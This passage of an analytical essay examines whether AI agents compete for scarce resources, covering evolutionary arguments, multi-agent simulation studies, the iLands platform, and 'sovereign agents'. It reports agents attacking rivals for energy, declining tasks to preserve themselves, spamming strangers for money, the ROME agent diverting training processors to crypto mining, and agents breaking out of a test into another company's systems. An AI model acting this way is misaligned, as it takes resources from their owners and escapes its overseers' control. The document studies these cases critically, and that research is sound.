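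For example, suppose half of all AI agents cut corners, and each of them leaves three copies while each careful agent leaves two. The covariance between cutting corners and the number of copies is 0.25, and the average number of copies is 2.5, so the share of agents that cut corners rises by 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Now suppose developers test the agents before anyone copies them and scrap some of those that cut corners.

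| Corner-cutting agents scrapped | Copies left by each, on average | Their share after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 60% | 98% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 55% | 86% |
| One third | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 1.5 | 43% | 5% |

Lewontin's conditions hold in every row except the third, where both kinds of agent leave the same number of copies. How often the developers catch corner-cutting determines whether it takes over or nearly disappears.

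### Developers as breeders

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point with dogs in *The Selfish Machine*. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others, so dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them breed. Eric Drexler's comparison of AI development to cattle breeding rests on the same idea.

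A population is domesticated, according to Boudry and Friederich, if humans control its reproduction. By that test, AI systems were still domesticated when Boudry and Friederich were writing, because people decided which systems to develop, release or withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a broad sense that includes breeding to show that AI products undergo it, but he bases his prediction of selfishness on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether evolution occurs, but they say it is decisive for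 which traits evolve. This criticism seems right, and it means that the three conditions alone can't establish that AI will become selfish.

Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. A company could similarly select agents for how much compute they win for it. The company would control these agents, and they would not be selfish in the ordinary sense, but they would still compete hard for compute.

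### Variation and inheritance

Hendrycks's argument requires only that AI agents vary, but Boudry and Friederich also ask where the variation comes from. In Tierra it came from small random errors, whereas AI developers make large changes on purpose and can partly predict the effects. Such changes can skip many of the small steps by which organisms adapt, so selection explains less of the result. But buyers and developers still choose between finished designs, and Boudry and Friederich consider that choice more important than the source of variation.

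They also disagree about inheritance. Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, while an AI developer can take ideas from any competitor. Hendrycks treats this borrowing as another way for later systems to resemble earlier ones, as natural selection requires. Boudry and Friederich think frequent borrowing mixes the lines of descent so thoroughly that natural selection becomes much weaker. This may not make AI any safer, because companies can copy a rival's dangerous shortcut as quickly as its safety test.

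### Who does the selecting

The most important disagreement is about how much choice developers have. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Hendrycks expects competition to punish developers who are too strict. In terms of the table, a developer that scraps half of its corner-cutting agents may lose customers to one that scraps none, so the strict developer's choices affect fewer and fewer of the agents in use.

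Boudry and Friederich accept that a market can produce results none of its participants intended, but they deny that it works like blind selection. They compare AI to aviation and nuclear power, other risky technologies that developed under competition. Aviation is a good comparison for faults that hurt the buyer, since no airline wants its planes to crash. It is a worse comparison for an agent that makes money for its owner by taking something from a stranger, because the owner has less reason to stop using it.

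People can also select only on traits they can see. An AI that understood how developers choose between systems might hide its selfishness until after release. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish. They add that a Darwinian process would require selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect this.

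Their reply answers the claim that selection creates selfish motives through deception, but selection can also favour misleading behaviour that has no motive behind it. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by merely appearing useful. If a test catches clumsy corner-cutting but misses the subtle kind, the subtle kind will become more common whatever the agents want. That would be a serious problem for users, although an agent that is good at passing tests doesn't necessarily want more compute.

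Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control of copying. They describe AI systems that copied themselves without supervision as "going feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. If the copies varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could favour the traits that Hendrycks fears.

Even then, Boudry and Friederich say, selection need not be blind, because intelligent systems might plan their own evolution. A planner could remove aggressive variants or limit the number of its copies, although a limit would work only while the planner had no serious rival, as with Shulman's superorganisms.

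Feral AI systems would also have a harder start than Tierra's programs, which got memory and processor time from the slicer automatically. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would first have to find a machine large enough to run on, then either pay the running cost or use the machine without its owner's permission.

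## Language-model agents given limited supplies in experiments

Unlike the programs in Tierra and Avida, language-model agents can foresee a shortage and offer a trade. Researchers have put them in simulated worlds with limited fish, food, energy or server time to see whether they share, trade, overuse the supply or attack one another.

### Sharing a fishery

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in one lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. A total catch of 50 tons from a full lake lets it refill, but after a catch of 80 it recovers only to 40. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a sheep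 pasture and a polluted river. Agents can't attack each other, and none of them dies.

The prompt explained the rules without encouraging either greed or cooperation. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never managed this, and most of those depleted the resource almost immediately. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to agents not working out the long-term effects of their catches, a mistake in reasoning more than a sign of greed. Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same helped them considerably. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's success rate from 53% to 33%.

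Newer models still struggle with the fishery. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) permanently removed any agent that could not cover 7 units of fish a round from its catch or savings. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35 in total, every agent survived all 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs. When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28, at least one agent starved in every run.

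In other runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. This raised success in the rich lake to 75%, although the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the poor lake, success rose only to 2.5%. The agents often drafted laws to expel a member, but they passed 1.6% of those that named a victim.

More reasoning ability doesn't reliably make models more cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment on contributions to a common fund in which reasoning-focused models took advantage of others' contributions more often than other models did.

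### The Sugarscape study

Agents in GovSim can harm each other only by taking too much. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents kill each other. Their simulation is based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and producing an offspring uses 150. An agent gains 50 units from each energy source it reaches. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and the program removes it. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt described these rules but set no goal.

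In runs of 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents and a renewing supply, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, but GPT-4.1-mini agents did not. The GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. They repeated this with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps, with a deadly poison zone in the way.

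| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Shared energy, without "game" sentence | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
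| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but the percentages and their spread are consistent with six trials per figure. If so, GPT-4o's 83% means five attacks in six trials. They conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

GPT-4o agents attacked more often in the empty world than in the populated one. But the two set-ups also differed in the number of agents, the distance between them and their starting energy, so the comparison doesn't show how attacks increase as energy falls. Killing the other agent could postpone death by at most 20 steps, though the agents may not have realised this because they could see only a few squares around them.

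When the path to the treasure was safe, every model always obeyed the instruction to fetch it except GPT-4o-mini, which obeyed half the time. When poison was in the way, four of the eight models obeyed only a third of the time. Masumori and Ikegami attribute this to self-preservation, but some of the refusals may have been sensible judgements that the task was impossible. The models that always obeyed despite the poison advanced about 7 squares, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. Poison that killed an agent only after it had delivered the treasure would be a better test of whether it valued its own survival.

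The results also don't look like a single survival instinct that varies in strength between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison but gave its energy away.

### The Energy Society

Energy in the Sugarscape study has nothing to do with how much computing an agent uses. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made it resemble a running cost by charging agents for every token they generate:

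energy cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters).

Five small models played together for 30 rounds, with five runs per condition. The agents had instructions to stay active and to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. A 4-billion-parameter model used 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and a 9-billion-parameter model used 45. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions, and those that answered the same question correctly split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some.

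With the individual goal, the three smallest models stayed active throughout every run. Qwen3-8B lasted 14 rounds on average and Qwen3.5-9B only 5. No agent donated anything.

With the collective goal, these two larger models were active for 19 and 10 rounds, because the others kept reviving them. The most generous agent, Gemma4-E4B, donated on 29% of its turns and itself shut down in two of the five runs. These donations were probably a poor way to increase the group's energy, because Qwen3.5-9B earned only about 36 units for every 100 it used, so most of what it received was lost.

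Hansen and colleagues also cut the number of questions from 12 to 6 a round. With the individual goal, the three small models still ran for all 30 rounds. The shortage was mild, because six questions are enough for five agents that each attempt at most one. Agents did choose the same question more often, though.

In another test, agents could give up 10 units and their turn to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B agents did so, four times in total and always when given the individual goal. Agents were a little more devious when advising each other, as those given the individual goal more often recommended the same question to several rivals, who would then have to split the reward.

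### The Survival Arena

Agents might cooperate more under mild shortage but stop cooperating when shortage is severe. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, reports this pattern and compares it to a psychological theory that people perform best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a 9-by-9 grid gathering food and tokens, which served as money. Each agent consumed a fixed amount of food every turn and died if it had none left. Instead of gathering, it could trade, attack, rest or train. The runs lasted up to 60 turns, and Pasichnyk varied only how much food each agent needed.

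| Food needed per turn | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks | Attacks per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1.7 | 76 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.2 | 63 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 29 | 6.9 | 61 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 16 | 5.2 | 39 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 4.0 | 19 | 9.5 |

The total number of trades falls at the highest levels partly because agents die and stop acting. The peak at level 5 remains when we count trades per 100 actions, but each row is a single run. A second run at level 2 gave a similar result, with 12 trades, but two earlier runs at that level, on an older version of the program, produced 37 and 4 trades. Differences between runs may therefore explain the whole peak.

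The attack rate stayed roughly constant, so these runs give little evidence that agents became more violent as they needed more food. But food was short even in the easiest setting, where the grid produced 24 units a turn and the 16 agents needed 32 in total.

### Crowding without hostility

Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, and his colleagues study a simpler kind of competition. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a shared supply. An agent scores a point if it requests a unit and there is enough for everyone who requested one, or if it stays out when too many others request one. Otherwise it loses a point.

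Suppose four agents share two units and each flips a coin to decide whether to request one. In five of the 16 equally likely outcomes, at least three agents request a unit, so the supply is overloaded 31.25% of the time. In 43 runs across several set-ups, agents using language models did worse than coin flipping. With four agents and two units, small models overloaded the supply 53.8% of the time and large ones 72.5%. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reason alike and so make the same choices.

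They acknowledge that the large and small models may have had different personality prompts, which could explain some of the gap. The 72.5% is also hard to reconcile with another of their results, which put 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model runs in a group that seldom took part in overloads. The groups, which they call tribes, are statistical clusters of agents with similar habits. The agents couldn't talk or form alliances.

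Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran seven agents on very small language models, the largest with 410 million parameters. Agents that used varied models and learned from experience overloaded the supply more than agents that flipped coins when it could serve fewer than about half the group, but they did better than the coin-flippers when it could serve more. However, Johnson set the coin-flippers' odds to match the supply, while the learning agents didn't know how large it was. Johnson also programmed the rules by which agents form tribes, so the experiment doesn't show that language models would form them on their own. When the supply could serve only one agent, some agents won 84% of rounds, mostly by staying out when it was overloaded rather than by getting any of it.

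In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found similar crowding in newer models. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish on either of two servers before a deadline. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round, when server A could handle six and server B two. After learning that A was working again, all nine agents using Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in each of 24 trials, so six jobs finished when eight could have. Selfishness can't explain the waste, because a selfish agent that had foreseen the crowding would have switched to B, where it was certain to succeed, rather than accept a 6 in 9 chance at A.

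Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, spread the requests more evenly for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### The results side by side

| Experiment | Supply | If it runs out | Models | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Fish, grass or clean water | The resource collapses | 15 | 15 per model | Best model sustained it in 53% of runs |
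| Rehm | Fish | An agent leaves permanently | 8 | 40 per condition | Without laws, nobody starved in 52.5% of runs in the rich lake and 0% in the poor one |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Energy on a grid | An agent dies | 8 | Probably 6 per figure | Three models attacked in half or more of the trials, five never |
| Hansen and colleagues | Energy spent on tokens | An agent shuts down until revived | 5 | 5 per condition | Many donations under the collective goal, almost no sabotage |
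| Pasichnyk | Food on a grid | An agent dies | 1 | Usually 1 per setting | Most trades at a middle level of need |
| Mori and Johnson | Units of shared capacity | Agents lose a point | 6 | 43 in total | More overloads than with coin flips |
| Johnson | Units of shared capacity | Agents lose a point | 6 | 20 per setting | Learning hurts when capacity is low, helps when it is high |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Places on two servers | A job misses its deadline | 5 | 12 per condition | Agents crowd one server and leave the other idle |

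### Are the agents playing a role?

The prompts in these experiments often suggest a story. Masumori and Ikegami tell their agents that they can "attack and kill" others and may "die". Pasichnyk says his prompt contains no hints about how to behave, but he begins it by telling the agent that it is "in a survival arena". Some researchers go further and make survival the goal, as in the standard prompt from *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025): "Your primary goal is to survive by maintaining your personal power". Since language models learn from human stories, an agent in such a world may simply do what a character in its position would.

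Masumori and Ikegami tested part of this by replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate", and saw similar behaviour. The "game" sentence made a bigger difference. They suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when given that sentence because it had treated the original scenario as a real threat, and that its aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the sentence might equally have given the model a different character to play. The drop from five attacks in six to one in six might also be due to chance. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time.

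Larger experiments confirm that small changes in wording can greatly affect agents' behavior. Rehm asked agents to vote on the same law in the same situation while varying one short note in the prompt. Agents approved their own removal in 2.5% to 91% of votes, depending on the note. In Mori and Johnson's experiment, groups of three cautious agents overloaded the supply 25% of the time, compared with 89% for groups of three optimists.

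This objection is strong against the claim that the models have an instinct, but weaker against the worry about what they might do, because an agent that deletes a rival's files while playing a desperate survivor still causes the loss. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that works properly under normal conditions but misbehaves when it faces dismissal if its company's losses continue. Agents with real bills to pay will also learn about them from text, some of which may sound desperate. To predict how these agents will behave, researchers would need to test them with the wording they will meet at work.

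### Does the energy matter to the model?

When a simulated agent dies, the program stops requesting that agent's next move from the model. In the two-agent trials, the same model apparently ran both agents, so it kept running no matter which agent died. An attack by one agent on the other therefore doesn't show that the model values its own continued operation.

The Energy Society makes it possible to check whether agents respond to the amount of energy charged per token. Hansen and colleagues repeated the experiment without the extra charge for larger models, which cut Qwen3.5-9B's rate to a third. Its energy use with the individual goal implies that it generated roughly 10,000 tokens a round at either rate. The other four models' output also barely changed. At the higher rate, Qwen3.5-9B shut down early in every run, although its prompt stated the charge per token and told it to stay active.

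Small models may not be able to control how long they reason, so this result doesn't prove that they were indifferent to energy. They responded to it in other ways, since donations stopped when no agent was shutting down. But the result is a reason to doubt that an agent will use less compute just because its prompt says it needs to.

### Scarcity or rivals?

An agent might attack because it is short of energy, because another agent is in its way, or because the prompt lists attacking as an option. The two-agent trials can't distinguish between these explanations because energy was always short and the other agent always carried some.

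Pasichnyk's early runs come closest to a test without scarcity. With the same number of food and token sources, there were 6 attacks when agents needed no food, 16 when they needed one unit a turn and 22 when they needed two. This suggests that need increases aggression, although agents still attacked without it. But there was only one run at each level, and in his later experiment the attack rate didn't rise steadily with need.

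Rehm's fishery provides better evidence, though about expulsion rather than violence. When he gave the group a reserve of 100 units in the poor lake, proposals to expel members almost disappeared. The lake and the number of agents hadn't changed, so the shortage must have prompted most of the proposals. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the reserve, and ten of the 40 runs ended with all five members still in the group.

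What an agent gains or loses by attacking probably matters as well. In the Sugarscape study, an agent could attack and move in the same step, and a successful attack gave it the victim's energy. Sabotage in the Energy Society used up a turn and earned nothing, which may be why it was so rare. These incentives don't explain everything, however. An attack in the Survival Arena used up a turn and a token and, as far as Pasichnyk describes it, brought no loot, but about one action in eight was an attack.

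Three changes to the two-agent trial would help distinguish between the explanations. The table shows the expected rate of attacks by agents if one explanation is entirely right.

| Version of the trial | Agents want energy | Agents follow a survival story | Agents use any action on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of energy, same wording | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Little energy, but the other agent has none and can't collect any | Rarely | Often | Often |
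| Little energy, with neutral words for energy, death and killing | Often | Rarely | Often |

Another version of the experiment could test whether agents kill for loot or to remove a competitor. Both agents would collect from the same sources, but a victim's energy would vanish when it died. An agent would then have no reason to kill for loot, but it could still gain by having the sources to itself.

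Researchers would need far more than six trials of each version, and about 40 of each to distinguish reliably between attack rates of 50% and 80%. They would also need to repeat the tests on current models, because the attacks in the Sugarscape study came from models released by mid-2025. Ezaki and colleagues used much newer models but gave them no way to attack.

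## AI agents that earn, buy or take computing resources

In 2026, a few developers gave agents budgets that stood for real computing bills and let them ask strangers for money to pay those bills. In a simulated survival game, by contrast, energy is only a number that the experimenter sets.

### How iLands works

iLands is a platform from PawLogic, a startup founded by Kaixin Tang, and it opened to the public in late July 2026. A user creates an agent with a name, a picture and a personality, and needs no programming skill to do so. The agent then runs on a language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, as Inc. Russia reports from an article in *Nature*. It keeps a memory of past events, sends emails, and can take on jobs for people or for other agents.

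Each agent has a balance of "tokens", which here means the platform's own currency, not pieces of text. An agent spends tokens whenever it thinks, writes or uses a tool. According to a post by Tang that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) copied on 10 September, about 1,000 tokens buy a dollar's worth of computing, a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent spends about 230 a day. That is about 23 cents a day, or $84 a year. Renting a whole GPU would cost far more, but an agent that thinks only now and then needs a tiny share of a machine.

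At that rate, one small sale would keep an agent running for months. The table is based on the assumption that outside money converts into tokens at the platform's usual rate.

| Amount | Tokens | Days at average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest starting grant | 3,000 | 13 |
| Largest starting grant | 10,000 | 43 |
| A $20 job | 20,000 | 87 |
| A $75 job | 75,000 | 326 |

An agent whose balance reaches zero enters what Tang calls "Deep Rest". It stops working, but the platform keeps its history and possessions, according to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), and it can resume once somebody adds tokens. Some agents' emails nevertheless describe running out as a matter of survival.

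When Tang wrote his post, 173 of iLands' more than 27,000 agents, or about 0.6%, were in Deep Rest. The share was probably so low because the platform had been open for less than seven weeks, and the largest grants last about six weeks at average spending. PawLogic was also covering much of the computing cost, and users could top up their agents' balances. Tang later told *Nature* that users still bought about 80% of the tokens.

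The figure of 173 may have quickly become outdated. The platform had more than 90,000 active agents in October, according to Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026), but iLands counted 77,508 on 23 October. The iLands count includes only agents in normal or low-power mode, so thousands may have run out of tokens between the two counts. Users may also have deleted agents, or the company may have changed how it counts them.

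### Asking strangers for work

An agent called Wren offered a local newspaper, The Long Island Advance, a 700-word article about the boundaries of the village of Patchogue for $75. According to Dagens PS, Wren wrote in its log on 29 September that it had earned nothing and had resources for only five more days. At average spending, five days of resources cost little more than a dollar.

Another agent, Yun, wrote to the news site Futurism that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Its advertisement on the platform had brought no orders in 26 days. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes Yun as saying that its budget "drains with every action", which made looking for work "a survival mechanic". Searching for work also used up some of that budget. Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child, which Tangermann took as an attempt to win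 sympathy. He thought the offers made no financial sense, because publishers could get machine-written articles from ChatGPT for free.

Some agents did find customers. Pip, then 12 days old, emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin on 9 September to ask for small paid jobs, saying it had enough resources for about two and a half months. Shevlin posted the email online. One reader offered Pip a $20 job and another paid it $50 to describe what it is like to exist as an AI agent, according to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a similar purchase by a podcaster who saw the same post. These buyers were paying at least partly for novelty, which would wear off if thousands of agents sold the same thing. Other sales look more like ordinary work, such as a $25 history of a railway tunnel that the platform lists on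 its website.

Most of the agents seem to have looked for customers in the same places. Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or offered paid work. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) gives the number as more than 50.

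This resembles the crowding in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, where agents that reasoned alike all chose the same machine. Agents looking for someone who might care about a struggling AI will each sensibly think of Sebo. Each extra email makes him less likely to answer any of them, and he answered none. The agents were competing for his attention without hostility, and perhaps without knowing about each other.

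The agents also competed with people for paid work. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received more than a dozen offers from them in three days, most to do research for about $25. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), he complains that the agents were after work he needed himself.

### What PawLogic decided and what the agents chose

Tang denied inventing the token shortage, saying it only reflects what electricity and computing cost. PawLogic similarly called scarcity a "natural constraint" in its launch announcement. The total bill is a natural constraint, because somebody has to pay for the computing. But PawLogic chose to divide that bill among the agents, give each its own balance, and stop any agent whose balance reached zero. It could instead have charged users a monthly fee, as many software companies do, and the agents would have used the same compute without having to look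 for money.

Tang told *Nature* that each agent has its own goals, relationships and resources. According to newmoney, the platform combines limited resources with financial incentives and leaves the agents to find ways of getting the tokens they need. Users choose the agents' personalities, so an agent created as a lonely child will presumably send its user more pitiful emails than one created as an accountant.

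Within those limits, the agents seem to have made many of their own decisions. After Sebo's complaint, Tang said that a review had found no "platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. His co-founder, Lijin Chen, said that the company hadn't expected agents to seek research partners. If both are right, PawLogic made the agents need money, and the agents came up with cold emails as a way to get it. The agents may also have chosen how to save money. Lider reports that they often pick DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is cheap to run, to make their balances last longer.

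Some of the choices had little to do with earning. PawLogic describes an agent that spent most of its income on studying architecture, earned almost nothing from it, and ran out of tokens. Others formed a group called Sanctuary, which pooled tokens to rescue agents that were close to stopping. When the platform limited how much agents could transfer in a day, the group recorded what its members owed each other and settled the debts later. PawLogic says it scripted none of this. The company benefits from making its agents seem lifelike, so its examples should be read with some caution, but they suggest that not every agent puts earning first when its balance is shrinking.

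Yun also told Futurism that it had not approached one publication because that publication has a policy against AI-written submissions. This is only one agent's account of itself, but it suggests that an agent short of resources may still follow other people's rules, at least when running out would only pause it.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), calls an economy of AI agents "permeable" if it is open to the human economy and "impermeable" if it is sealed off. iLands is permeable because its agents can email anyone and a stranger's dollars can pay for their computing, so the shortage reached people outside the platform. In an impermeable version, the agents could have competed only with each other and could not have contacted Sebo.

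### Agents that pay suppliers directly

An iLands agent depends on PawLogic, which holds its balance and can stop it. A project by the developer Sigil Wen, launched in February 2026, was meant to avoid this kind of dependence. TBPN Digest (2026) describes agents with cryptocurrency wallets that could rent compute, buy web addresses and pay for the language models they ran on, without a person approving each step. Each agent could also edit its own code, and its goal was to earn enough to cover its costs.

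Wen argued that any agent that sustains itself has to bring in revenue, because compute is finite and costs money. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't explain why an agent would have the goal of sustaining itself. In this project, Wen gave the agent that goal.

### The ROME case

ROME is a language-model agent for programming and similar tasks. Teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained it by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Nobody had given the agent bills to pay, but according to its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), during training it diverted processors the team had set aside for that training to cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by doing calculations.

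The developers learned of the problem when a firewall flagged suspicious activity on their training servers. They first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, so they compared the times with their records of the agent's actions. The activity coincided with episodes in which the agent was using its tools and running code, and the developers found in the logs that the agent had started the steps responsible. Neither its instructions nor its tasks called for mining.

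This is good evidence that the agent's own actions, not an outsider or an instruction, caused the activity. It is much weaker evidence about why the agent acted that way. The developers call such behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools, but they say the tasks didn't need the mining and don't identify a goal it served, so the word "instrumental" explains little. They didn't show that the agent planned to spend the proceeds, or that it wanted money or compute at all.

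There are at least two other possible explanations. Language models are trained on a lot of text about people who mine cryptocurrency on powerful processors, often on other people's machines, so an agent that controlled such processors might have imitated them. Alternatively, the mining might have begun as one of the many odd things an agent tries during training. If the agent mined and still completed its task, the reward for the task could have reinforced both behaviors.

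More detailed records could help decide between these explanations. A plan would be more likely if the agent had written beforehand that it needed money, or had later tried to spend what it mined. Accidental training would be the better explanation if mining became more common only after episodes in which it happened to come before a reward. In either case, mining left the owner of the processors with less compute for training and a higher bill.

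A case from October 2026 is similarly hard to interpret. A group of volunteers investigated agents that had tried more than 2,600 times to collect data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. As bait, the group hid a tip about a free AI service in its preliminary report. The agents sent messages to the service's mailbox, which the group secretly controlled. Tencent's AI unit later said the activity came from a test of an outside model in which the agents had browsed the web in unplanned ways, Dagens PS reports. The agents may have been trying to get extra AI for their work, or they may have just followed up whatever they found on the page.

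### Sovereign agents

In the autumn of 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a report on agents that would secure their own computing and keep running without human oversight. Its author, Ben Hayum, calls them "sovereign agents". They could copy themselves across networks and resist attempts to switch them off. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* summarises three ways in which Hayum thinks an agent could become sovereign:

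- Someone tells it to survive.
- Someone gives it a task so long or difficult that it never finishes.
- It concludes that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its task.

Wen's project is close to the first route. Hayum refers to what is apparently the same project as a platform called Conway. Its developers claimed to have built an AI that could support itself, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents could do little at the time but have improved considerably since. The second and third routes don't require anyone to tell the agent to survive, by the same reasoning as in Stuart Russell's coffee robot example.

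Hayum worries mainly that such agents could build computing infrastructure that is spread out, hard to trace and able to withstand attacks. Nobody would then have a reliable way to stop them, and people might lose control permanently. He imagines a varied population of increasingly intelligent agents that attack essential services or train more capable successors.

The report's eight recommendations include having developers and government agencies test for sovereign agents and study them in secure environments. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* reports that Hayum wants laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. People who build or release sovereign agents would be liable for damage the agents cause. The United States would lead an international effort to limit the release of models whose parameters anyone can download.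 In case these measures fail, the report also recommends preparing to limit what sovereign agents could do.

Tests of unauthorised self-copying have found that getting lasting access to hardware and paying for it are major obstacles for AI agents. Hayum's proposals on identity and payments would help keep those obstacles in place. Projects like Wen's partly remove the payment obstacle, because the developer gives the agent a working wallet.

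In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the best-known escape of the year, but it did not produce a sovereign agent. The agents kept running on OpenAI's machines, and Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that they did not copy their parameters or look for other compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

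Hyperdimensional still predicts that sovereign agents will emerge eventually, partly because of instrumental convergence, but the Hugging Face incident adds little support to that argument. The agents had left their test environment and could have tried to secure their own hardware, but their task apparently gave them no reason to.

### Imposed scarcity, instrumental use and accident

The simplest explanation for the emails from iLands is that the agents were responding to a shortage their designers had imposed. PawLogic could test this by giving some agents a balance that never falls, without changing their personalities or email access. If those agents stopped asking for money, the shortage was probably the cause. If they kept asking, they may have been playing the role of a struggling freelancer, which is common in the human writing that language models are trained on. Pip's email fits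 either explanation, because Pip asked for work while it still had enough resources for more than two months.

The iLands agents treated tokens as a means to an end, and their choice of a cheaper model is a clear example of instrumental reasoning if they made it to stay active longer. But the platform had made staying active depend on tokens and had encouraged the agents to earn them. Stronger evidence for instrumental convergence would be an agent with an ordinary task and no budget constraint that worked out for itself that more compute would help, and then acquired some. ROME took compute without being asked, but nobody has shown that it did so to complete a task.

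If ROME's mining was an accident of training, its developers could address it by restricting what the agent can access and correcting the rewards. These measures would do less to restrain an agent that wanted the money for a purpose, since it could look for another way to get it. On iLands, PawLogic could remove most of the pressure by changing how it charges for computing.

The iLands case also weakens the claim that software has little reason to compete because it never evolved under scarcity. PawLogic created a reason by giving agents a small budget and stopping them when it runs out. Within three months, users had made tens of thousands of agents subject to this rule.

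## Whether abundant resources remove the reason to take from humans

The agents on iLands competed for computing power from data centres on Earth. A far more capable AI might be able to leave Earth, and the solar system holds vastly more energy and matter than people use. The middle version of the claim that software escapes scarcity is that this abundance would leave an AI with little reason to take what humans need.

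### How little of the Sun humans use

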